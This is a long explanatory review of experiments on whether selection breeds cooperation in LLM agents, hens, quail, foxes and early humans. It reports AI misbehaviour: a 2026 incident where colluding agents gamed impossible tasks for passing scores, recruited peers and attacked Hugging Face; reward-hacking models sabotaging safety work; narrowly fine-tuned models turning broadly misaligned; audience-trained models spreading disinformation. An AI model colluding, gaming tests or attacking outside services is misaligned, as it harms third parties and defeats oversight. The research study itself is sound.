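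| Chance that the match ends after a round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Final copies of GPT-4o mini | Final copies of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 88% | 85% | 3 | 2 |
| 25 percent | 87% | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 96% | 2% | 0 | 16 |

In the third tournament, the only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. Selection favored the model that could detect when cooperation was no longer beneficial, and the resulting population must have scored little more than 1 point per move, whereas a population of cooperators would have scored 3.

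Each tournament ran only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little, but luck is a less likely explanation for why nearly everything but Gemini was eliminated. In a separate tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, the researchers put these two models together with Claude 3 Haiku, some random players, and a player that guesses its opponent's strategy. All three language models cooperated more than 90 percent of the time. Gemini's readiness to defect therefore depended on the conditions, which makes a model like it hard to assess from one environment.

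### Whether reasoning makes models defect

Several experiments suggest that models that reason more before choosing cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado let models keep 100 points or put them into a pool that was doubled and split equally. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20 percent of the time. Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that o1-type models also struggled to cooperate in repeated public goods games, while some ordinary models sustained cooperation. The answers to the button poll that Agarwal describes also fit this pattern, though they are informal.

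Payne and Alloui-Cros's results complicate this. In matches with a 10 percent chance of ending, the newer Gemini model cooperated more than its predecessor (85 percent versus 63 percent). It nearly stopped cooperating only when matches were likely to end immediately. The two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, but the pattern is what one would expect if better judgment made an agent more sensitive to whether cooperation benefits it. Such an agent would defect in a one-time game but could cooperate more reliably in a long one.

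Training on reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, further trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 10,600 examples of general reasoning. Teams of the retrained model cooperated in 31 percent of rounds in a team prisoner's dilemma, compared with 25 percent for the original model. However, the original wasn't very cooperative to begin with, so it had less cooperation to lose than GPT-4o.

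### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-replicated experiment of this kind. It models 512 people who each use an AI assistant and copy the setup of others who seem to be doing better. A setup combines a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with an attitude (Collective or Selfish). The models wrote their strategies in advance as code, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game. A user who copies a setup draws a random strategy from the matching set, so selection can only change how common each of the six kinds of agent is and can't improve any of them.

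In each generation, the users play four games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each user then compares scores with one other user, and is more likely to copy that user's setup if that user scored higher. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for every combination of game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they can't build reputations.

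The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest total a group could earn and 100 percent at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double and everyone shares them | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk: half the group must contribute or everyone loses a benefit | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
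| Common pool: taking too much prevents regrowth | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the users are Collective, a random group of four is all Collective one time in sixteen. Such a group can do very well, and others then copy its members. In groups of 64 this practically never happens, and every group has about the same mixture.

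Group size also changes how much contributors get back in the public goods game, which may matter just as much. The game doubles contributions and splits them among the players, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in when the group has four members, but only about 3 percent when it has 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of group selection. Increasing the multiplier along with the group size would separate the two.

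The attitude labels are also a poor guide to behavior. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy against all possible histories of a short game. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated 39 percent of the time, compared with 67 or 68 percent for the other two models. Gemini's Selfish strategies were more likely to open by cooperating than the other models' Selfish strategies. Selection can therefore preserve good results without preserving the disposition the designer named. In the common-pool game with groups of four, welfare was still 91 percent even though Gemini users made up 84 percent of the final population and were split almost evenly between the two attitudes.

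### Moral types among hunter-gatherers

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the payoff table with a small simulated society in which agents gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each agent's prompt assigns it a moral type. Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody, even when exploited. Reciprocal agents help those who help in return, kin-focused agents care only about family, and selfish agents care about nobody but still have children. Children inherit their parents' type without mutation.

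Each run began with two agents of each type, and most runs used GPT-5-mini. The table shows the number of runs in which each type survived to step 80. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
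| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from the universal agents' help and spent the surplus on their own families. When food was scarce, other agents avoided hunting with them. According to Zhou and colleagues, hiding agents' types helped the universal agents because universal agents treat everyone alike and nobody mistakes them for an enemy, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged a cooperator and refused to help it. This is similar to the earlier argument that checking a partner can do more harm than good.

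There were too few runs and founders to establish much of this. Each type had two founders, so one early death removes half a lineage. Universal agents survived all four runs with hidden types and four of the eight in the first setting, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in seven if hiding the types had no effect. The success of kin-focused agents in the first setting is better supported, because they also came out ahead in most runs with two other models.

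The selfish agents are also weaker opponents than the theory calls for. A capable selfish agent would join hunts and share food for as long as that benefited it. Zhou and colleagues report that the selfish agents instead attacked each other as rivals and that the other agents soon recognized them. Their prompt told them to care about nobody, and they followed it so plainly that another model could usually identify each agent's type from the record of its behavior. The simulation therefore tests how open selfishness fares against open kindness, but not whether kindness can outlast a rival that appears kind for as long as that benefits it.

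### Winning an audience

In all these games, agents gain by dealing with other players. Batu El and James Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) instead had models compete for the approval of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and training then reinforced what had won the audience over. This changed the models' weights rather than just their prompts.

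A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent while disinformation nearly tripled, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The training reinforced whatever pleased the audience, including some false claims. The researchers did not reward lying itself, just as nobody rewarded secrecy in the robots that stopped lighting up near food.

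Agents can lose good behavior even when they aren't competing with other agents. Shao and colleagues, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by updating their model, memory, tools or workflow. Safety training became less effective as some agents accumulated memories, and others introduced security flaws into tools they made and reused. The problems also affected agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model. For example, suppose a customer-service agent saves the conversations that customers rated highly. Its memory is then a small selection environment, with customer ratings as the measure of fitness. Many of the saved conversations will involve refunds, so the agent may start offering refunds to people who aren't entitled to them.

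### What decides between cooperation and deception

These experiments differ in how soon bad conduct reduces an agent's own score. Suppose an exaggeration gains a seller $g$ today, buyers discover it with probability $q$, and discovery costs the seller $L$ in later sales. Exaggeration spreads when $g > qL$. If the audience judges a single message and never returns, $L$ is zero, so any exaggeration that works will spread. In the donor game, the next donor always sees how much an agent gave last time and can give less in response.

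| Setting | How others can respond to bad conduct | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| Donor game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The next donor sees it and can give less | Generosity, in three runs of five |
| Prisoner's dilemma that usually ends after one round | They rarely get the chance | Defection |
| Public goods in groups of 64 | They can stop contributing, which hurts everyone | The Selfish attitude |
| Messages to an audience | They see only the message | Deception |

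Payne and Alloui-Cros varied this factor alone by running the same players with different chances of the match ending, and defection took over only when most matches ended after one round. The four settings in the table also differ in other ways, including their models and whether the weights changed. GPT-4o became less generous in the donor game even though reputations were available, so giving partners a chance to respond isn't enough, and the model also has to write strategies that use that chance.

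A designer can avoid competition between individuals by giving every agent the same rulebook. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* does this with six agents that gather resources, work on team projects and try to avoid elimination. A program proposes changes to the rulebook, tests them in the simulation and keeps those that work. As with the reward network that five Cleanup players shared, a rule can't spread by helping one agent exploit another that follows a different rule. It can still spread by raising the society's score at the expense of something the score doesn't measure.

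### Cooperative seeds without selection

Hsing and colleagues ran their test of general reasoning as a control for a different method, which spreads cooperation by argument, without copying any agents. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each round and then vote. The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, argue for cooperation in 10,000 simulated games. They kept the examples that gave principled reasons for cooperating whatever the other team did, and trained Qwen3-14B on them to produce what they call a seed. Adding one seed to four unmodified agents raised cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 percent in versions of the game that the seed hadn't trained on. With five seeds, cooperation was 95.6 percent.

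When seeds could announce their votes but not argue, cooperation with one seed was only 38 percent, which suggests that the arguments matter. But with three or four such seeds it was still only 50 percent, even though three votes are a majority. Either being unable to argue changed how the seeds voted, or the figure includes an opposing team that kept defecting. Some of the arguments' effect lasted after the researchers replaced three seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 percent, still far above where unmodified teams started.

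The team then tested the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulation where 100 agents need two kinds of food and have to trade to get enough of both. Every agent received a prompt telling it to exploit others. A population of only trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 percent of encounters, compared with 21.6 percent for a population of unmodified agents. So training the weights produced a disposition that persisted in a new environment despite a contrary prompt, unlike a prompted disposition. But trading also kept the agents alive, so the trained agents may have been just as selfish and better at looking after themselves.

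That comparison doesn't show that a few seeds can convert a population. When Hsing and colleagues mixed seeds with neutral agents in Sugarscape, trades between two neutral agents succeeded 34.8 percent of the time without seeds, 30.2 percent when two in five agents were seeds, and 38.2 percent when half were. Agents there talk in pairs, so an argument reaches one listener at a time. Persuasion can also reduce cooperation, as when a seed trained to argue for defection cut it from 62 to 13 percent in a team of Llama agents.

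Cooperative seeds would be vulnerable if selection were added. Their training examples left out retaliation, so they are likely to keep voting to cooperate with a team that keeps defecting. Each round, their team would then lose 6 points and the other team would gain 6. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3, and if both defect, each loses 3. These are the payoffs of a donation game in which cooperating takes 3 points from a team and gives the other team 9, with 3 points then subtracted from everyone. If teams left copies according to their points, teams that always cooperated would spread only if their relatedness to the teams they met was above one third.

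## What animal breeding and human history show

Selection shaped the dispositions of hens, foxes and people, whose minds are far more complex than those of the robots or the Cleanup agents. Breeders have seen a disposition change within a few generations in hens and foxes. Human evolution happened only once, over a long period and without controls, and nobody recorded most of it.

### Hens scored by the cage

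Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so breeding from them to get more eggs can reduce the total number instead.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, scored whole cages rather than individual hens. He began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a laying breed. Each cage held the daughters of one father, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a unit. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports nine hens per cage. The hens were at least half-sisters, so the design combined group scoring with a relatedness of about one quarter.

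Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, and most of the improvement came by the third. Average survival during the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. If the hens had lived longer but kept laying at the old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, so more than half the gain in egg output came from longer survival.

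Muir also kept an unselected line in single cages, where 9.1 percent died, so the selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone. Better management could still explain part of the improvement. A later comparison in shared cages, reported by the USDA (the US Department of Agriculture), is more informative. Mortality was 20 percent in the selected line, 54 percent in the unselected line it came from, and 89 percent in a commercial line.

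The commercial hens had different ancestors, so their 89 percent doesn't show how much harm came from choosing the best individual layers. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, write that individual selection from the same starting population also worsened survival. The 1996 comparisons, however, were with the unselected and commercial lines.

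Quail provide a cleaner test. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that researchers selected for weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. In one line, they considered only how a bird's genes affected its own growth. The birds got no heavier, and more of them died. In the other line, they also considered how those genes affected its cage mates, and the birds got heavier.

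The genetic estimates of Muir and colleagues explain why. Their cages held 16 quail, and birds with genes for fast growth tended to slow the growth of their cage mates. Suppose selection increases the birds' own tendency to grow by 10 grams. By these estimates, each bird then also reduces the weight of each of its 15 cage mates by about half a gram. Every bird therefore loses about 7.3 grams to its cage mates and ends up only 2.7 grams heavier.

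Muir and colleagues then tested the effect of housing alone. They ranked quail by the same statistical method in both treatments, but one treatment housed each bird with half-siblings or closer relatives and the other housed it with birds from different families. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the mixed ones.

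Keeping or rejecting whole families quickly leads to inbreeding. Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group's performance 20 percent of the weight in the score would achieve nearly the best possible result while preserving more families. Designers of artificial agents could similarly lose useful variety if they copied only the top groups.

### Gentle in the cage

The USDA describes the selected hens as a "kinder, gentler line". In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) tested this description by keeping selected, unselected and commercial hens, all with intact beaks, in cages of twelve. The selected hens fought least and the commercial hens most.

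In staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected hens behaved no differently from unselected hens, but the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. The selected birds also weren't generally less fearful than the unselected line.

The score was based on the survival and laying of hens, so selection produced hens that fought less with their cage mates but did not directly favor gentle males. The selected hens may just be less inclined to peck in a crowded cage. The results do not show that they care how their neighbors fare.

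### Foxes that don't fear a hand

In the late 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes to find out whether selecting for behavior alone would produce the other typical features of domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Each fox was tested by putting a hand into its cage, and he bred those that reacted with the least fear. Within about ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention. Some also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears. Biologists call these traits together the domestication syndrome, and the experiment became the main evidence that selection for tameness causes it.

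*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred them since the 1880s. The farmers selected for unusual coats. They may also have favored calm animals without intending to, since most foxes wouldn't breed in captivity and females often ate their young. A 1922 photograph shows a farmer holding one of his foxes, and another picture shows a Canadian farm fox with white patches and a floppy ear. The Soviet fur industry bought 65 pairs in 1928.

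Belyaev was therefore selecting among tendencies the population already had, which helps explain the speed of the change. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he had to stop. Selecting among a language model's prompts is similarly limited to characters the model can already play.

The physical changes were also less common than the usual story suggests.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
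|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues found no data showing that the tamer foxes in the selected population were more likely to have any of these traits. Both populations descended from few animals, so even the larger differences could be due to chance. Other changes may follow directly from lower fear. The unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. In an early study, the less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, but they stopped breeding early if they became more fearful with age.

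Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the beginning, disputed this account in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. She accepted that a few of the farm foxes, under 10 percent, weren't very fearful or aggressive. That is more than enough variation for selection to act on. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but objects that their criteria exclude features found in nearly all domestic animals. *Straw Foxes* (Zeder 2020) also criticizes their evaluation of the syndrome. The dispute is mainly about coats, ears and skulls, and Lord and colleagues agree that the selected foxes inherit real differences in social behavior.

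Tameness may consist of a lack of fear, a liking for people, or both. Belyaev's test rewarded both traits, because either could lead a fox to tolerate a hand. Lord and colleagues define tamability as the ease with which an animal forms social bonds with other species, which requires more than calm. Reports of foxes seeking attention suggest that they became fond of people as well as less afraid of them.

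The foxes' fondness for people may have followed from their low fear. Young foxes form social bonds during a limited period, and its timing differs between the selected and unselected foxes. A cub that isn't afraid of people can bond with them as it would with other foxes. If so, selection against fear produced fondness only because foxes already had a capacity for bonding. An artificial agent without that capacity might stop avoiding people without becoming fond of them.

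A fox could also be fond of people's company without caring how they fare, much like Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey. To find out whether a fox cares about its keeper, one would have to see what it does when the keeper needs help and the fox gets neither food nor attention for helping.

### Whether other minds would become kind

People do sometimes pass that kind of test, so an AI that grows up among other agents might come to care about others as humans did. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, rejects this hope in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), arguing that human kindness depended on many details that wouldn't recur.

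Kindness presumably helped our ancestors leave more children by making them easier to trust. But an evolved agent could also earn trust through a record of honesty or a mind that others can inspect, or it could merge with its allies entirely. Even if it adopted some of its partners' goals, it might differ from us in how many it adopted, how patient it was and what it counted as cheating.

Soares also thinks empathy may depend on a shortcut in the brain. If people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI that uses separate machinery to model itself and others could receive the same training and develop no empathy.

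An agent that examines its own motives might remove its kindness. Suppose it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or to no one.

The experiments with artificial agents support the first part of this argument. Mutual extortion led Meulemans and colleagues' learners to cooperate, and something like a conservation rule led agents to cooperate in Harvest.

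In the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*, Steven Byrnes again prefers engineering social drives to a blind evolutionary search. Another commenter adds that our ancestral environment matters only through the minds it produced, so engineers could copy the relevant design without repeating the history. Both are good replies to the claim that kindness can't be achieved, but they don't help anyone who wants to produce it by selection, because they replace selection with engineering.

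A better defense of selection is that a designer can hold constant some conditions that evolution never did. For instance, the designer could require every agent to use one network to model both itself and others, so that selection works only on minds with Soares's shortcut. The designer could also hide reputations, so that a record of honesty no longer wins partners. Muir did something comparable when he kept or rejected whole cages of hens, because a hen could no longer get ahead by harming her cage mates. Such conditions rule out some alternatives to kindness, but only those the designer thinks of.

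The argument about reflection is hard to settle. One commenter replies that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid changes it expects to remove that value. In Soares's own example, reflection makes someone kinder, as a person who enjoys mocking opponents has a slight doubt about it and eventually reforms. The example supports his point that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can have large effects, but it doesn't show which direction an AI would take.

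### Altruism and war

Selection among human groups may also have limited whom people care about. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulated 20 groups of 26 adults, meant to resemble foragers from before about 7,000 years ago. People inherit whether they are altruistic and whether they are tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them (parochial). An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that the whole group shares. Tolerant people can gain up to 0.026 from peaceful contact with another group. Only parochial altruists fight.

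The *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* sets out the model's rules. Suppose parochial altruists make up 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. If their meeting is hostile, there is a 20 percent chance of war. The stronger group wins 60 percent of wars, and the rest are draws. Each fighter has a 14 percent chance of dying, and after a defeat, half of the losing group's remaining members die. Children of the winners replace the dead. A quarter of each group migrates every generation.

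In this model, altruism and hostility each lower the payoff of the person who has the trait, so neither could spread alone, but the two could persist together. Over 50,000 generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| People who are altruists | About 15% | About 85% |
| People who are parochial | About 15% | About 85% |
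| People who are both | 4% | About 67% |
| Meetings that are hostile | 24% | About 75% |

In the warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population died in war each generation. The population could switch between states in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Everyone would do best in a population of tolerant altruists, who would earn 0.036 each. Tolerant people who aren't altruists would earn 0.026, and parochial altruists at most 0.01, even without counting war deaths. Yet tolerant altruists were rare in both states. Group size is constant in the model, so a rich group leaves no more descendants than a poor one unless it conquers its neighbors. Muir instead compared cages of hens by egg production and survival, so the hens never had to fight another cage. A designer can likewise compare groups of agents by their results without making them fight. This removes that reason for hostility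 to evolve, but it doesn't teach the agents how to treat outsiders they have never met.

Choi and Bowles admit there is no evidence for genes like those in their model, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism. In their model, tolerant altruists don't fight even when another group attacks, and no one trades with peaceful groups but defends against hostile ones. Adding that type might change the result.

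Another question is how common war was. Choi and Bowles compare their 3.6 percent with an estimate from Bowles's earlier work that is more than three times as high. But when Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies in 2013, they classed most as homicides and a minority as war.

An experiment in Papua New Guinea found the behavior the model is meant to explain. People gave more to members of their own language group. They also punished ungenerous treatment of their own group's members more severely when the offender was an outsider. Either culture or genes could produce this pattern.

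### Strangers and animals

Humans also care about people and animals that the model's parochial altruists would ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that concern for distant strangers is an evolved instinct "misfiring". If so, its reach depends on what happens to trigger the instinct. If it comes from moral reflection instead, agents would need to reason about morality as well as have the instinct to develop this concern.

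A commenter on Soares's essay argues that because human altruism extends to animals, it can't depend on knowing the details of human values. It may instead aim at empowering others, as Cannell proposes for AI. Another commenter objects that the easiest way to empower people might be to change them so much that they lose their present goals.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* summarizes a related argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because people can be fond of animals and still treat them only as well as the business allows. Muir's breeding program improved the well-being of hens by adapting them to crowded cages, and the extra eggs made it profitable. The farmers who bred unusually friendly foxes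 sold them for fur or as breeding stock.

Human history shows that concern can extend well beyond the partners with whom it evolved, but it can still be too weak to change how people treat those they care about. An agent with a human range of concern might donate to strangers or run a factory farm. A designer would have to test both whether the agent cares about outsiders and how much it would give up for them.

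### From animals to artificial agents

Hens, foxes and people aren't independent trials, because they share ancestors and have brains that work in broadly similar ways. Kindness may therefore be common among animals for reasons that don't apply to machines. Their power was also limited, since foxes depended on their keepers for food and even a dictator needs other people. A commenter on *The Curious Case of Pretty Good Human Inner/Outer Alignment* attributes human niceness largely to repeated encounters and to living among others with similar strategies, and doubts that a very powerful AI would have either reason to cooperate with us.

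Findings about group selection are easier to apply to evolved agents, because the reasoning doesn't depend on brains. Changing who lived together or whose results counted in selection had large effects in hens, quail and simulated robots. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes similar results in flour beetles, where selecting groups changed population size but selecting individuals didn't, and in a plant whose leaf area responded only to group selection.

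Conclusions about motives are less likely to carry over, but designers of artificial agents can study motives in ways breeders can't. Belyaev couldn't have started again with the same 130 foxes to find out whether their descendants became fond of people because they had lost their fear. Someone evolving artificial agents can save the first generation, rerun the selection from it, and inspect the resulting networks.

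## Whether the disposition extends to humans and survives new conditions

An agent that cooperates in the environment that selected it would face at least four changes when it leaves. Its partners would be people instead of fellow agents. It might become much more powerful than they are. It would sometimes be able to cheat without anyone finding out or retaliating. And engineers would probably train it further, with rewards unrelated to cooperation. An agent could remain cooperative after one of these changes but not another, so each needs separate evidence.

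### Humans in place of fellow agents

Selection within a population of agents favors concern for partners in that population. In Alger and Weibull's model, agents that can tell groups apart evolve no moral concern for outsiders, and people are easy to tell from programs. The concern could still extend to people, much as human sympathy extends to animals, if something people share with agents triggers it, such as visibly needing help.

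An incident in July 2026 shows how far apart cooperation among agents and concern for people can be. OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at cybersecurity and intended each one to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

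Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to get a passing score anyway. Some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

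If an agent's test score were its fitness, some of this help would count as biological altruism, though it may not have required much sacrifice. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and one told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its help could save hundreds. The helpers were probably also helping copies of themselves. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the main participant was a single internal OpenAI model and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

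Nobody has shown that selection among agents produced the behavior, though it may look like Hamilton's rule at work, since the agents are closely related and give up little by helping each other. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, and Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) caution in *Alignment by Socialization* that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired it. The agents may have picked up teamwork from human writing, or from training that rewarded finishing tasks by any means. Brennan and colleagues also note that the investigation documented refusals and restraint, so the agents didn't all behave alike.

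The incident does show that cooperation among agents and concern for humans are separate things to measure. Agents cooperate when they share work, keep agreements and give things up for each other. They have concern for humans when their choices take into account what happens to people, including people who contribute nothing to the group. A designer who scores only cooperation could select agents that work well with each other but are indifferent to everyone else. Cooperation then makes that indifference more dangerous, since METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

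A direct test would select a population for mutual help under known rules, then give its members a choice between the group's interests and a person's. The July agents can't substitute for that test because their selection history is unknown.

### More power than the partner

Reciprocity protects only partners who can reciprocate. If an agent becomes so powerful that its partner can neither reward nor punish it, it no longer gains anything by helping. An agent that wanted its partner to do well would still have the same reason to help.

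The closest evidence comes from agents whose partners never retaliate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a method called Advantage Alignment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents defected against a partner that always defected. With a partner that always cooperated, they earned close to the payoff for mutual cooperation, although they could have earned more by defecting. The result is an average over eight training runs, with 256 games each.

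The agents treated this partner better than self-interest requires, but they may never have worked out that it would put up with anything. An agent that cooperates only because it expects retaliation otherwise will treat such a partner well until it discovers that the partner won't retaliate. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to tell the agent that its partner can't respond and check that it understands.

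A game with a few points at stake is a poor test of how an agent would behave with real power over people. Cannell's test of agents that have gained power over a sealed world is meant to address this problem.

### Nobody returns the help or finds out

When players know which round is the last, they can't expect cooperation in that round to be repaid, even though no one's power has changed. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or take. Passing lets the pot of money grow, while taking ends the game in the taker's favor. If the players pass all the way to the end, they share the money in the "fair-end" version and get nothing in the "zero-end" version.

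Each model was asked for its choice at every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, including at its last turn. In the zero-end game, its probability of taking rose sharply in the second half. Passing at the end of that game leaves both players with nothing, so even an altruist should take, and the rise isn't evidence of selfishness. The fair-end result is more interesting because the model gave up money when its partner could no longer respond.

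None of the other models was as cooperative, and the cooperation declined between successive versions of OpenAI's frontier model. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have corrected the model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If so, the apparent generosity was partly a habit of being agreeable, and it disappeared as a side effect of the correction. The models also gave up no real money, and a model can describe a generous choice without being disposed to make one.

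Agents can benefit as much from explaining away bad conduct as from hiding it. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models to have either a prosocial or an antisocial outlook and put them in groups of five that shared a resource. Antisocial groups lasted 1.1 months on average, and none of 15 runs reached month 12. One antisocial agent among four ordinary ones was enough to break cooperation, and it sometimes planned its excuses before taking its catch.

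These experiments do not test the case that matters most for a deployed agent, in which it believes that neither the person affected nor anyone else will ever know what it did. That belief is hard to create in an experiment because somebody is recording the agent's behavior.

### Further training

An agent's rewards after deployment may have little to do with those that selected it. In experiments with language models, narrow training can change conduct very broadly, so training on unrelated tasks might alter the agent's good conduct even if that conduct depends on one narrow part of the network.

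Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, in some cases praising Nazi ideology or saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so it depended on whether writing the code looked like a betrayal of the user.

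Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without any malicious examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. MacDiarmid's team trained models first on documents about such exploits, then on coding tasks where the exploits worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety work.

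Competition for an audience has weaker and less consistent effects. El and Zou found that disinformation in one model's social media posts nearly tripled after training, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent in their other model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why training on narrow data can change a model's behavior broadly. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data acted through the same small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, which existed before the training. When researchers blocked these patterns throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been trained on bad data, misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4 percent. Bad training data apparently makes a model more like a character it could already play. Agents evolved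 from random weights have no such characters to begin with, so their dispositions might change less broadly, or in some other way.

Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than one given the same amount of ordinary training, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the gain came from rewarding those traits.

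They then trained models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

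The second model learned to give bad advice almost as well as the first, but became much less misaligned elsewhere. However, the first model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behavior in the same way.

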